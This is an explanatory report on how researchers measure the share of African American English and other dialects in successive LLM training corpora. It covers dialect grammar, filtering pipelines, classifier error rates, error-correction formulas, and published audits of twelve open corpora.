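# Measuring how well dialects are represented in successive training corpora and language models

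## Dialects, training corpora and the two things to be measured

A dialect is a rule-governed variety of a language tied to a region or a social group. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn language from large collections of text, most of it copied from the web, which developers filter heavily before training. The filters tend to favour writing that resembles edited prose in the standard variety, the one that schools, publishers and governments prefer. They may therefore remove a larger share of dialect text than of other text, and models trained on what remains may handle dialect less well. Models also now write part of the web, and later developers collect that writing as training text, so a loss of dialect in one round of training could lead to further loss in the next.

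Most of the research concerns African American English (AAE), a variety used by many but not all African Americans, and by some other people. A smaller body of work covers dialects of Arabic, Korean and British English.

### Dialects have rules

Linguists use "dialect" to mean any variety of a language, so everyone speaks at least one (Rickford, *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, 1997). In everyday speech, the word often means a defective form of a language. Rickford was writing after the school board of Oakland, California, had set off a national row by recognising the speech of its African American students. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) responded to the same row, describing African American English (AAE) as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

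The first is habitual "be". *He be runnin* means that he usually runs or is usually running, not that he is running now. For the latter, a speaker of AAE can say *He runnin*. Standard English needs a word such as "usually" to make this distinction. APiCS Online's *African American English*, a chapter in an atlas of contact languages, gives the sentence *Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands*, meaning that the pools are usually there. The same sentence about one particular pool is ungrammatical, because a pool built in one place cannot be there only some of the time.

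The second construction is the dropped copula, the verb "to be" when it links a subject to a description. Speakers can say *She a teacher* or *She is a teacher*, but they cannot drop the verb everywhere. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum explains that the verb stays when it is in the past tense (*I was cool*), when its subject is "I" (*I'm all right*), when it is negative (*I ain't no fool*) and when it is stressed, as it is at the end of a phrase (*what color he is*). Habitual "be" stays too. Pullum compares the pattern with contraction in Standard English, where *he is my brother* can become *he's my brother* but nobody writes *what color he's*. APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker* gives a sentence with both constructions, *She be telling people she eight*, which means she generally tells people she is eight.

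A reader who knows only Standard English, or a program based only on its rules, will treat *He be runnin* as a mistake. AAE speakers can also keep the copula. *She is a teacher* is grammatical in both AAE and Standard English, so a text by an AAE speaker may contain nothing that marks it as AAE. Rickford doubts that anyone uses every AAE feature all the time, and he notes that the distinctive verb forms are more common in informal conversation than in writing. A count of AAE in written text therefore includes only the AAE that differs visibly from Standard English.

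A standard variety is a dialect that has acquired a special position. Trudgill (1999), in *Standard English*, describes standardisation as determination, codification and stabilisation. Roughly, a society settles on a variety for public purposes, dictionaries and grammars record its form, and the form becomes fixed. Yule, in *Language and variation*, describes the result as the English of newspapers, books and classrooms, and it is therefore the variety with the most edited text. The division is sharper in the Arab world, where people use Modern Standard Arabic in institutions and formal writing but regional dialects in conversation, an arrangement that linguists call diglossia. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, adds that dialects with little written standardisation vary more in spelling, which makes them harder for software to recognise.

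AAE is also called African American Language (AAL), African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and, mostly in the press of the 1990s, Ebonics. Some studies call the variety they compare it with Standard American English, and others call it White Mainstream English (WME). Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) chose AAL and WME in *Data Caricatures* to draw attention to the role of race in how the two are ranked. This report uses AAE and Standard American English, whichever names a study used.

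### How developers make a pretraining corpus

A language model is a program that predicts the next token from the tokens before it. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word. The pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which the model first learns to predict tokens. A filter is any rule or model used to select which documents enter the corpus.

Many filters are classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled by people or other programs, then compute a probability for each category. A threshold is the cut-off that turns the probability into a decision. Dialect researchers use classifiers too. Deas, Vente and colleagues set a threshold of 0.8 when they gathered AAE web pages on which to test filters, and one of 0.3 when they looked for AAE grammar inside documents written largely in the standard variety. A page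 with a probability of 0.5 would count as AAE only under the lower threshold.

Developers follow broadly similar steps to turn web text into a training corpus, although the order varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents these steps unusually completely and can serve as the main example.

**Web crawl.** Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of its releases, with a cut-off at the end of 2024. Some dialect is lost before any filter runs, because a crawl can collect only what people have written down and posted openly. Deas, Vente and colleagues point out, for instance, that transcripts of natural AAE conversation are scarce online. Model-written text can also first enter at this stage, because the archive includes pages that people produced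 with chatbots, generally without a label.

**Language identification.** A classifier estimates the language of each page, and the developers discard pages in languages they do not want. Text in a dialect of English can receive a lower probability of being English than standard text does, and a strict threshold then removes it. Some pipelines repeat the check, which gives such text more chances to fail. *CORTEX* (2026) describes three passes: a fast filter, a second classifier, and a quality score that marks down pages not in the target language. For Olmo 3, language identification and rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam and adult sites cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

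**Removal of duplicates.** Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents. This step involves no judgement about language, but it can still shift the balance between varieties if pages in one have more copies than pages in another. Song lyrics are a likely example, because many sites reprint them.

**Quality filter.** Developers score each page by its resemblance to text they regard as good, or against a list of desirable qualities. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes "grammatical correctness" among its criteria, and a scorer that judges correctness by Standard English grammar would penalise *He be runnin*. Olmo 3's developers trained a classifier on positive and negative examples, then sorted the pages of each topic into twenty bands by score. They drew more heavily on the higher bands and repeated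 some good pages, so the proportion of dialect in their pool of documents may differ from the proportion in the training mix. That mix contains text from 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original crawl.

The positive examples for this classifier included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. Model-written text can therefore influence a corpus without being included in it, because the classifier selects human-written pages that resemble its positive examples.

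A **toxicity filter** is meant to remove abusive or sexual material. The simplest kind is a block list, which removes every page that contains a listed word. C4, an older and much-studied corpus, was filtered with one. JoyAI-LLM Flash uses a classifier for sensitive content instead. A block list removes pages regardless of how the word is used, so a community whose ordinary conversation includes listed words will lose harmless pages along with harmful ones.

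**Rewriting.** Some developers now have a model rephrase web pages before training. One of the prompts in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) was for turning Common Crawl pages into "clear, coherent, well-structured English" of the kind found in Wikipedia. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model, describes how pages with low scores for educational value were rewritten as textbook passages, children's textbook passages or blog posts. This reduced about 84 billion tokens to 73 billion, and the paper notes that the shorter versions probably omit colloquial content. Rewriting can therefore remove dialect and add model-written text at the same time. Because the document stays in the corpus and its subject is unchanged, an audit that looked only at which pages the filters had kept would miss the change in language variety.

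**Training.** Developers then adjust the model to better predict the text in the corpus. In later stages they add smaller, more selective sets of material, such as worked problems and sample conversations, some of which they generate with other models.

### Dialect share and dialect competence

Dialect share is the fraction of a corpus that is in a given dialect, and it depends on the unit of counting. If one document in a thousand is in African American English (AAE), and AAE documents are half as long as the average, the share is 0.1% by documents and 0.05% by words. A third way to measure dialect is to count grammatical features, such as habitual "be", which also picks up dialect inside documents that are mostly in standard English.

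Dialect competence is how well a model predicts, understands or writes a dialect. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues tested it by hiding phrases in African American English (AAE) text for models to fill in, and by asking models to rewrite AAE in the standard variety and vice versa.

The most basic measure is prediction loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln *p*. If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.5 and "be" a probability of 0.01 after the word "She", the loss on the second word is about 0.7 when the text reads "She is" and about 4.6 when it reads "She be". The loss is then averaged over all the tokens of a text, and a lower average means better prediction.

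Share and competence can change independently. Suppose one corpus has a billion documents, of which a million (0.1%) are in AAE, and its successor has four billion, of which two million (0.05%) are in AAE. The share has halved, but a model trained on the second corpus has twice as many AAE documents to learn from and may well predict AAE better. If the share instead stayed at 0.1% but song lyrics replaced conversations as the source of the AAE, an audit would show no change, though the model would probably get worse at everyday AAE. A larger model or a different final stage of training could also alter competence without any change to the corpus.

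### How would anyone know that a dialect is losing ground?

Suppose a laboratory releases a corpus and a model every year, and each release counts as one generation. To learn whether AAE's share of the corpora is shrinking, researchers would have to run the same classifier on every release, with the same threshold and unit of counting. Otherwise, a change in the method could be mistaken for a change in the text. Even with a fixed method, the classifier's errors matter, because if a dialect makes up a tenth of a percent of a corpus, standard pages mislabeled as that dialect can easily outnumber the pages actually written in it.

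Measuring the models likewise requires a fixed set of dialect texts or tasks, along with comparable material in the standard variety. New models tend to improve at almost everything, so a model may predict AAE better than its predecessor did and still show a wider gap between AAE and Standard American English. Whether that counts as a decline in representation depends on whether the concern is how well the model serves AAE speakers or how well it serves them compared with other users.

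Two such series would show what happened but not what caused it. To establish that losses compound, a researcher would also have to show that a dialect's smaller share of the training corpus made a model less competent in it, and that the model's own writing then reduced the dialect's share of the next corpus.

The two series are also hard to obtain for the same systems. Outsiders can test the competence of almost any model that the public can use, but they can measure a dialect's share of the training corpus only if the developer has released it. Deas, Vente and colleagues could not examine the training text of GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they worked with open corpora, some built to imitate commercial ones.

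## Dialect classifiers and their errors

No one can read several hundred million documents to see which are in AAE, so researchers rely on classifiers. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built the classifier used for most published counts, including those of Deas and colleagues. They trained it on Twitter messages and census data, and it does not analyze grammar. Other programs search for grammatical constructions, but they also make errors, and even a low error rate can distort the count of a rare dialect.

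### How the AAE classifier works

Blodgett and colleagues had no large collection of text that people had labelled as AAE or not AAE, so they used location as a substitute. They reasoned that messages from neighbourhoods with many African American residents would contain more AAE.

The researchers began with an archive of 16 billion public tweets from 2013. About 90 million had coordinates that matched a census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets from users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

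For each message, the researchers looked up what percentage of local residents were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these percentages over all of a user's messages, giving each user four numbers. Someone who tweeted only from a neighbourhood that was 70% black would have 0.7 for that category, whatever their own race. Blogs and web pages don't come with coordinates, so the next step was to learn which words were associated with which neighbourhoods.

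For this they used a mixed-membership model, which allows a single message to combine several kinds of language. The model has four "topics", one for each census category, and each topic gives a probability for each of the 191,873 words in the vocabulary. In the model, an author picks a topic for each word and then draws the word using that topic's probabilities. The mix of topics in a message tends to resemble the author's census numbers but can depart from them, which allows for people who write some messages in AAE and others in Standard American English.

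Nobody tells the model which words belong to which topic. It starts with provisional assignments and revises them one word at a time, over 300 rounds. The probability of assigning a word *w*, in message *m* by user *u*, to topic *k* is proportional to

(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α·π_uk) / (N_m + α)

Here N_wk is the number of times word *w* is currently in topic *k*, and N_k is the total number of words in that topic. N_mk and N_m are the number of words in the message that are in topic *k* and in any topic. π_uk is the user's census number for topic *k*, V is the vocabulary size, β is a smoothing constant, and α, which the researchers set to 10, controls how strongly the census numbers influence the result. The left-hand fraction is large when topic *k* already contains many instances of the word, and the right-hand one is large when much of the rest of the message is in topic *k*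 or the user's census number for it is high. Over many rounds, words that occur mostly in tweets from black neighbourhoods collect in the same topic. The spelling *iont*, for "I don't", was eventually 931 times as probable in the African American topic as outside it, and *talmbout*, for "talking about", 810 times.

For a new text of unknown origin, Blodgett and colleagues keep the finished word lists and drop the census numbers. Each word in the text now divides its weight among the four topics, in proportion to

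(N_k + 1/16) × φ_k(w)

where φ_k(w) is the word's probability in topic *k* and N_k is the weight that the other words in the text have given to that topic. The calculation repeats until the weights settle. The text's score for AAE is the average weight that its words give to the African American topic.

### What the score measures

This score estimates the fraction of a text's words that came from the African American topic. Studies usually call it a probability and set a threshold on it, but a score of 0.8 does not mean that four out of five such texts are in AAE.

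A single word can have a large effect on that fraction. Suppose a message has five words, one far more common in the African American topic than elsewhere and four equally common in all topics. Those four words are not evidence for any topic, but the formula assigns them to topics based on the rest of the message, and the final score is about 0.88. Real messages are rarely so simple, but the example shows how a few distinctive words can take a text over the usual threshold of 0.8.

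The classifier ignores word order, so *He be runnin* would get the same score with its words in reverse order. It also barely detects a dropped copula, because it can only weigh words that are present, and everyone uses the three words in *She a teacher*. An AAE speaker who writes with standard spelling and everyday vocabulary may therefore get a low score even if their grammar is plainly AAE.

The topics also include words that have little to do with dialect. Among the words most typical of the African American topic, Blodgett and colleagues found internet abbreviations such as *kmsl*, which do not correspond to any feature in the linguistic literature on AAE. In an early version with only two topics, Spanish words were placed in the African American one. With four topics, they moved to the "Asian" topic along with other foreign languages. That topic's correlation with the share of Asian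 residents was only 0.29, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three topics and their respective groups.

Still, vocabulary and grammar are correlated on Twitter. Blodgett and colleagues found that habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in messages from users with high African American scores as in messages from users with high white scores. The future marker *gon* (*then she gon be single*) was 14 times as frequent, and *done* for a completed action (*I done laughed so hard*) 9 times. All three constructions became more common as a message's score rose to 0.7 or 0.8, then less common above that. The researchers suggest that this is because the highest-scoring messages were shorter. The decline would also be expected if the top scores went to messages made up mostly of distinctive words, with little room for full sentences.

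The classifier is therefore a reasonable way to gather tweets that are likely to contain AAE, which was its original purpose. Counting AAE in a web corpus is harder, because web pages contain many kinds of text that the classifier was not trained on.

### Programs that look for grammar

*Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties* (Masis, Neal and colleagues, 2022) presents CGEdit, a program that detects individual constructions. The AAE version covers 17, including habitual "be", the dropped copula and multiple negation (*I ain't doing nothing wrong*).

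CGEdit trains a detector on contrast sets, which are groups of very similar sentences where only some contain the construction. *He at home*, for example, has a dropped copula, and *He is at home* does not. Software proposes small edits to a sentence, using word sequences that are common in a real corpus, and a person selects and labels the usable results. Because the sentences in a set share most of their words, the detector has to learn the construction itself. Masis and colleagues report that the method improved precision, the fraction of flagged items that are correct, by up to 16 percentage points among the 100 sentences that the detector ranked highest for a construction. This test does not measure recall, the fraction of real instances that the detector finds.

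*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) measured CGEdit's precision and recall on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers, in which a linguist had marked five constructions. Its precision averaged 0.78 and its recall 0.70. It did worst on verbs without the third-person -s (*when he come down here*), where it found only 43% of the excerpts that contained the construction. These results probably overstate its accuracy, since CGEdit had trained on interviews from the same collection. Deas and colleagues use CGEdit only to look at trends across large sets of documents, and point out that its developers did not design it for internet text.

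CGEdit also counts constructions, which dialects can share, rather than dialects themselves. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) describes an earlier detector for 22 features of Indian English, many of which also occur in other dialects. Speakers of Indian English and AAE both drop the copula, so a rise in dropped copulas from one corpus to the next could mean more AAE, more Indian English or more of several other varieties.

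The linguist Jonathan Dunn has developed a third kind of classifier, which uses a whole grammar at once. *Stability of Syntactic Dialect Classification Over Space and Time* (Dunn and Wong, 2022) tests a version that uses 6,119 constructions, which a program learned from tweets by English speakers in 18 countries. Each construction is a sequence of slots. For example, one is "ability to" followed by any verb, and another is *ur* followed by an adjective and a noun, as in *ur own money*. The classifier counts how often each construction occurs in a 500-word sample and predicts the author's country from these frequencies.

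Dunn and Wong also trained a classifier on vocabulary alone, and it was the most accurate of those they compared. But its most useful words included *auckland* and *jacinda* (after the prime minister Jacinda Ardern) for New Zealand, and *toronto* and *trudeau* for Canada. It could identify where people lived from the subjects they wrote about, without learning much about their dialect. An AAE classifier could do well on a test set for the same reason, if the set's AAE texts also differ from the others in subject.

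Grammar-based classifiers avoid this problem, but they depend on the text from which they learned their grammar. *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification* (2019), an earlier paper by Dunn, found that the density of learned constructions in samples from different countries was highest for British English and similar varieties and lowest for less well-represented ones, such as the English of the Philippines and Portugal. If a construction is missing from the grammar, the classifier cannot use it to identify a dialect.

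### How often AAE speakers agree with the classifier

Deas and colleagues checked the 2016 classifier on C4, using three annotators who speak AAE and have a background in linguistics or computational linguistics. The annotators read 1,054 texts the classifier had flagged and judged whether any part of each showed features or terms typical of AAE. They agreed well on this question, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

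| Classifier score | Documents in C4 | Approximate share of the sample | Texts with AAE features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 10% | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 15% | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 30% | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 35% | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 10% | 23.0% |

The annotators found AAE in fewer than half of the texts in every band, and the proportion was lowest in the band with the highest classifier scores. Many of the texts without AAE were lists of search terms or names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne. Such a list can consist almost entirely of words typical of the African American topic, whereas a person writing in AAE also uses words that are common in every topic, such as "the", "to" and "with".

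Deas and colleagues oversampled texts with high scores because earlier studies had used a threshold of 0.8. They also took three-quarters of the sample from the filtered version of C4 and the rest from pages that its block list had removed. A simple average over the sample, about 34%, would therefore be misleading. Weighting each band by its number of documents gives about 42%. The weighted figure depends heavily on the lowest band, which has 70% of the documents but only about a hundred of the annotated texts, so its sampling error is roughly seven percentage points in either direction.

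The bands also leave out most of what the classifier flagged. They total 60,204 documents, but the published count for C4 is 280,604. Deas and colleagues included any document for which AAE was the most likely of the four categories or had a score above 0.3, so the remaining 220,000 or so must have scored below 0.5. The table has no human judgements for these documents. Their confirmed fraction could be higher if the trend in the table continues, or lower if they are mostly standard English pages with a few distinctive words.

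On C4, a stricter threshold gives a smaller set of documents and, unusually, a lower proportion that contain AAE. Only 1,042 documents score 0.8 or more, and by the same weighting about 30% of them contain AAE.

### Why small errors matter for a rare dialect

Sensitivity and specificity describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the fraction of dialect documents that the classifier flags. Specificity is the fraction of other documents that it does not flag.

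Suppose 0.10% of a corpus is in AAE, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999, which most people would consider excellent. Out of a million documents, 1,000 are in AAE, and the classifier flags 800 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000. The measured share is therefore 0.18%, and more than half of the 1,799 flagged documents are not in AAE.

Suppose the next release of the corpus has half as much AAE, a true share of 0.05%. The classifier flags 400 AAE documents and about 1,000 others, for a measured share of 0.14%. AAE has declined by 50%, but the measured share has declined by only 22%, because the number of false positives has stayed about the same.

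The measured share can also change when the true share of AAE does not. If the true share stays at 0.10% but specificity falls from 0.999 to 0.9985, perhaps because the new release has more pages of song titles, false positives rise to about 1,500 per million and the measured share rises from 0.18% to 0.23%. If the true share also halves, the measured share rises only to 0.19%, and an auditor would report that AAE had held steady or grown slightly.

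| True share of AAE | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.18% |
| 0.05% | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.14% |
| 0.10% | 0.8 | 0.9985 | 0.23% |
| 0.05% | 0.8 | 0.9985 | 0.19% |

Changes in sensitivity affect the measured share much less than changes in specificity, because sensitivity applies only to the thousand documents that are in AAE, while specificity applies to the 999,000 that are not. If sensitivity fell from 0.8 to 0.7 in the first row, the measured share would drop only from 0.18% to 0.17%.

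### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they have a standard solution, the Rogan–Gladen correction. If *p* is the true share, the measured share is made up of correct and incorrect detections:

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

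With an observed share of 0.1799%, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999, the formula gives the correct share, 0.10%. It also recovers the fall to 0.05% in the next release.

However, the correction needs the right error rates for each corpus. If specificity has fallen to 0.9985 and the auditor still uses 0.999, the formula corrects the measured 0.23% to 0.16%, although the true share is still 0.10%. If AAE's share has halved and specificity has fallen, the formula gives 0.11%, so the corrected figures also show a small increase.

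Results from Deas and colleagues suggest that error rates differ greatly between corpora. In C4, an estimated 35,000 documents, or 0.01% of the corpus, scored at least 0.5 but had no AAE features according to the annotators. This is a minimum for the rate of false detections, because it leaves out documents that scored below 0.5. In FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational value, the classifier flagged only 0.0009% of documents. Even if every one of those was an error, the rate would be less than a tenth of the rate in C4. Educational pages presumably contain few lists of rappers, which may explain part of the difference. Subtracting C4's error rate from the share flagged in FineWeb-Edu would give a negative estimate for AAE.

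Differences in the type of text have a similar effect. *Finding Variants for Construction-Based Dialectometry* (2021) does not directly compare its two collections of English, one of them from the web, because they differ in register, the style of language people use for a particular purpose. In a direct comparison, a difference in register could be mistaken for a difference in dialect. Successive training corpora can also differ in register, for example if a developer adds forum posts or removes shopping sites.

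Sensitivity depends on who the writers are. Dunn and Wong measured their classifier's accuracy by city and found wide variation within every country. On average it identified 65% of Canadian samples correctly, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 100% depending on the place. In New Zealand it ranged from 8% to 62% and was lower in rural areas. If a new corpus had more text from places where the classifier does badly, the measured amount of Canadian or New Zealand English would fall even if the true amount had not changed.

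A better approach is to estimate the errors separately for each corpus. Annotators would read a random sample of the flagged documents from each release to estimate how many were flagged correctly. Estimating how many documents the classifier missed is much harder. In the example above, it misses 200 AAE documents per million, so annotators would have to read about 5,000 unflagged documents to find one. Researchers can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from documents that score just below the threshold, but this will not find AAE that the classifier scores near zero.

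### How classifiers age

Dunn and Wong measured how quickly changes in language and in what people write about affect a dialect classifier. They trained the classifier on tweets from July to December 2018 and tested it on each month from January 2019 to December 2021. The tweets came from 1,120 cities in 12 countries, including the United States, Ireland, India, Ghana and the Philippines. Every monthly test set had the same number of samples from each city, so changes in the results could not come from changes in the mix of cities.

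The accuracy figures are F-scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For all 12 dialects together, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.58 over the three years. The score of a classifier that used only function words, such as "of" and "was", fell from 0.48 to 0.44.

The decline was about equally fast for nearly every dialect, which Dunn and Wong interpret as a general ageing of the model. The exception was New Zealand English, for which recall fell faster than for the other dialects but precision did not. They conclude that New Zealand English itself had become more like other varieties. For the six countries where English is mainly a second language with a colonial history, the error rate did not change faster for any one dialect, but there were changes in which dialects the classifier confused with each other.

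Even if auditors use the same classifier throughout, its error rates can change over time, which makes it hard to compare corpora from different years. The standard AAE classifier learned its vocabulary from tweets sent in 2013, and auditors now apply it to corpora with pages from a decade later. It cannot count newer slang as evidence of AAE, which lowers its sensitivity, and it still counts words that have spread from AAE to other speakers, which lowers its specificity. Blodgett and colleagues found a possible example of such spread even in the 2013 data. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, only *brotha* was not more typical of the African American topic, and they suggest that it had passed into general use.

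Dunn and Wong's figures concern national varieties and a different method, so they cannot be used to estimate how fast the AAE classifier is losing accuracy. A researcher could estimate this by having AAE speakers label equal-sized samples of flagged pages from different years. A researcher could also replace the old classifier with a new one, provided that both are run on at least one common corpus to measure how their results differ.

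### Texts that belong to more than one dialect

The calculations so far have assumed that every document either is or is not in a given dialect. Many documents are harder to sort, and a sentence such as *She is a teacher* belongs to both AAE and Standard American English, so no single label for it is complete.

The problem is worse for varieties that closely resemble each other. Researchers often label test sentences by the writer's location. Suppose someone in Cairo posts a short Arabic sentence that people in Khartoum would also say. If the classifier labels it Sudanese, that counts as an error, although a Sudanese reader would accept the label. Measured accuracy is then too low, and improving the classifier might not raise it. Some of the errors in Dunn and Wong's tests may be of this kind. In the first month of tests, the classifier confused Canadian English with American English 1,488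 times, but with Indian English only 48 times and Pakistani English 7 times.

Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that a sizeable part of the texts flagged by the AAE classifier were in varieties of English other than AAE or the standard. One passage, which they identified as Hawaiian Creole, includes the words *make us shame cuz we no mo husban*. Spellings such as *cuz* and *da* occur in both Hawaiian Creole and AAE. The classifier has no category for Hawaiian Creole, Nigerian Pidgin or Southern white English, so it has to place text in these varieties among its four topics. If a filter removed Hawaiian Creole from a corpus, an audit could therefore record the loss as a loss of AAE.

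One remedy is to allow several labels, or none, for each text. Annotators would judge, for each dialect, whether one of its speakers could have written the text. The resulting shares can add up to more than 100%, so auditors would need to report how much text counts towards more than one dialect. It would also help to report separately how much text has features found mainly in one dialect. This amount is smaller, but changes in it are easier to interpret.

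### Language models as dialect taggers

Large language models can also label dialect, since they can take whole sentences into account and need no special training for the task. De Timmerman and colleagues asked two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, to find the five AAE constructions in the same 100 interview excerpts on which they tested CGEdit. They ran Gemini with and without its reasoning mode, in which it generates intermediate steps before answering.

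With a fixed set of instructions, all three versions found nearly everything, with recall between 0.92 and 0.99, but they also flagged a great deal that was not there. The researchers then had each model write its own instructions, after telling it that it was producing too many false positives. This improved precision:

| Tagger | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
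| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| CGEdit | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Gemini with reasoning was clearly the best. When the models made mistakes, they had nearly always misread real speech rather than invented it. For instance, they sometimes labelled *we was* as a dropped copula, although the verb is there. Both models date from April 2025 and were smaller versions of their developers' main models, so newer ones may well do better.

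However, the excerpts came from interviews with AAE speakers, and 63 of the 100 contained at least one of the five constructions. False positives matter far more in a web corpus because it contains far less AAE. Gemini with reasoning found all 30 excerpts with a dropped copula but also flagged 14 of the 70 without one, a specificity of 0.8. If 1% of the documents in a corpus had a dropped copula and the error rate stayed the same, only about one in twenty flagged documents would actually have one.

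The same model made no false detections of habitual "be" in 88 excerpts. Even this is weak evidence, because a tagger with a 1% false-detection rate would have about a 40% chance of the same result. Showing that the rate was below 0.05%, the size of the drop in specificity that spoiled the comparison above, would take about 6,000 excerpts without a false detection.

The number of queries is another obstacle. De Timmerman and colleagues queried the model separately for each construction and took a majority vote of five answers, which makes 25 queries per excerpt. Classifying C4 this way would take about nine billion queries. Using a language model only to check documents already flagged by a classifier that needs less compute would be more practical. This could remove the lists of search terms and musicians, but it would not recover any AAE that the first classifier had missed.

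AAE speakers would still have to check the results. In De Timmerman and colleagues' study, one linguist provided all the correct answers, and no AAE speakers were available to annotate. Commercial models are also awkward for comparisons over time, because their developers can change or withdraw them between one corpus and the next. But anyone can keep a copy of CGEdit or the 2016 classifier and run it again on a later release.

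## What audits of training corpora have found

Researchers audit a corpus for dialect by running a classifier over its documents and dividing the number it flags by the total. Deas and colleagues did this for 12 open English corpora and concluded that African American English (AAE) is underrepresented in all of them. They reported that it made up at most 0.18% of the documents in any corpus. "Underrepresented" implies a comparison, so the meaning of this finding depends on what that share is compared with.

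### What dialect share is measured against

Suppose a corpus has N documents. Let d_i be 1 if document *i* is in the dialect and 0 if it is not, and let w_i be its length in words. Then

share by documents = Σ d_i / N

share by words = Σ (d_i × w_i) / Σ w_i

For grammatical features, the usual measure is the fraction of documents that contain a given construction, such as a dropped copula.

A dialect's share of a corpus by documents can differ noticeably from its share by words. In one of Deas and colleagues' experiments, the AAE texts were on average 35% shorter than the standard ones. At that length, a share of 0.18% by documents would be about 0.12% by words. The share by words is closer to what a model learns from, since models train on tokens, but the figures for whole corpora are all by documents.

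The total also needs careful interpretation because copyright restrictions limited the researchers to part of the text in two of the corpora, The Pile and RedPajama. Their shares reflect the text that outsiders can still download, which may differ from what developers trained on.

Deas and colleagues compare their results with the number of AAE speakers, citing the linguist Lisa Green's estimate that 80% of African Americans speak AAE. That makes AAE speakers roughly 10% of Americans, while AAE's share of C4 is 0.07%, about 140 times smaller. By this benchmark, a dialect is underrepresented if its share of the corpus is smaller than its speakers' share of the population.

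Even a perfect copy of the web would probably fall far short of the 10% benchmark for African American English (AAE), because the benchmark counts people and the audit counts documents. Many of those documents are shop listings, manuals or news reports, which hardly anyone would write in AAE. AAE speakers also write a lot of standard English, and people outside the United States write a good part of the English-language web.

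Another possible benchmark is the amount of AAE that people have posted on the web. AAE would then be underrepresented if developers had failed to collect or keep some of it. This benchmark is fairer to the developers but hard to measure, because any count of the web has to start from someone's crawl.

An auditor can also compare the finished corpus with the crawl before filtering. By this comparison, African American English (AAE) is underrepresented if the filters removed a larger share of it than of the other text. Researchers can measure this directly if they have the text from before and after filtering.

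The benchmarks are related by a simple identity:

corpus share / speaker share = (web share / speaker share) × (crawl share / web share) × (corpus share / crawl share)

The following example uses invented figures for everything except the speakers:

| Stage | AAE share | Relative to the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers in the US population | 10% | |
| English pages on the web | 0.20% | 0.02 |
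| Pages in the crawl | 0.16% | 0.8 |
| Pages left after filtering | 0.08% | 0.5 |

AAE's share of this corpus is 125 times smaller than its share of speakers, but the filters account for only a factor of two. Perfectly neutral filters would double AAE's share, which would still be about 60 times smaller than its share of speakers. To get much closer, the developer would have to find AAE outside the crawl. An audit that reports only the comparison with speakers cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to filtering.

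### AAE in 12 corpora

Deas and colleagues classified every document in eight of the corpora. The other four have more than three billion documents each, so they drew random files from each one until they had 250 gigabytes. They counted C4 twice, with and without its block list, so the table below has 13 rows. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the number of flagged documents divided by the number classified, as a check on the printed percentage.

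| Corpus | Documents classified | Flagged as AAE | Printed share | Share from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 858 | 0.01% | 0.011% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% | 0.078% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% | 0.033% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% | 0.077% |
| C4 without block list | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% | 0.113% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% | 0.118% |
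| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% | 0.0065% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% | 0.125% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.02% ± 0.001 | **0.133%** |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% ± 0.004 | 0.011% |
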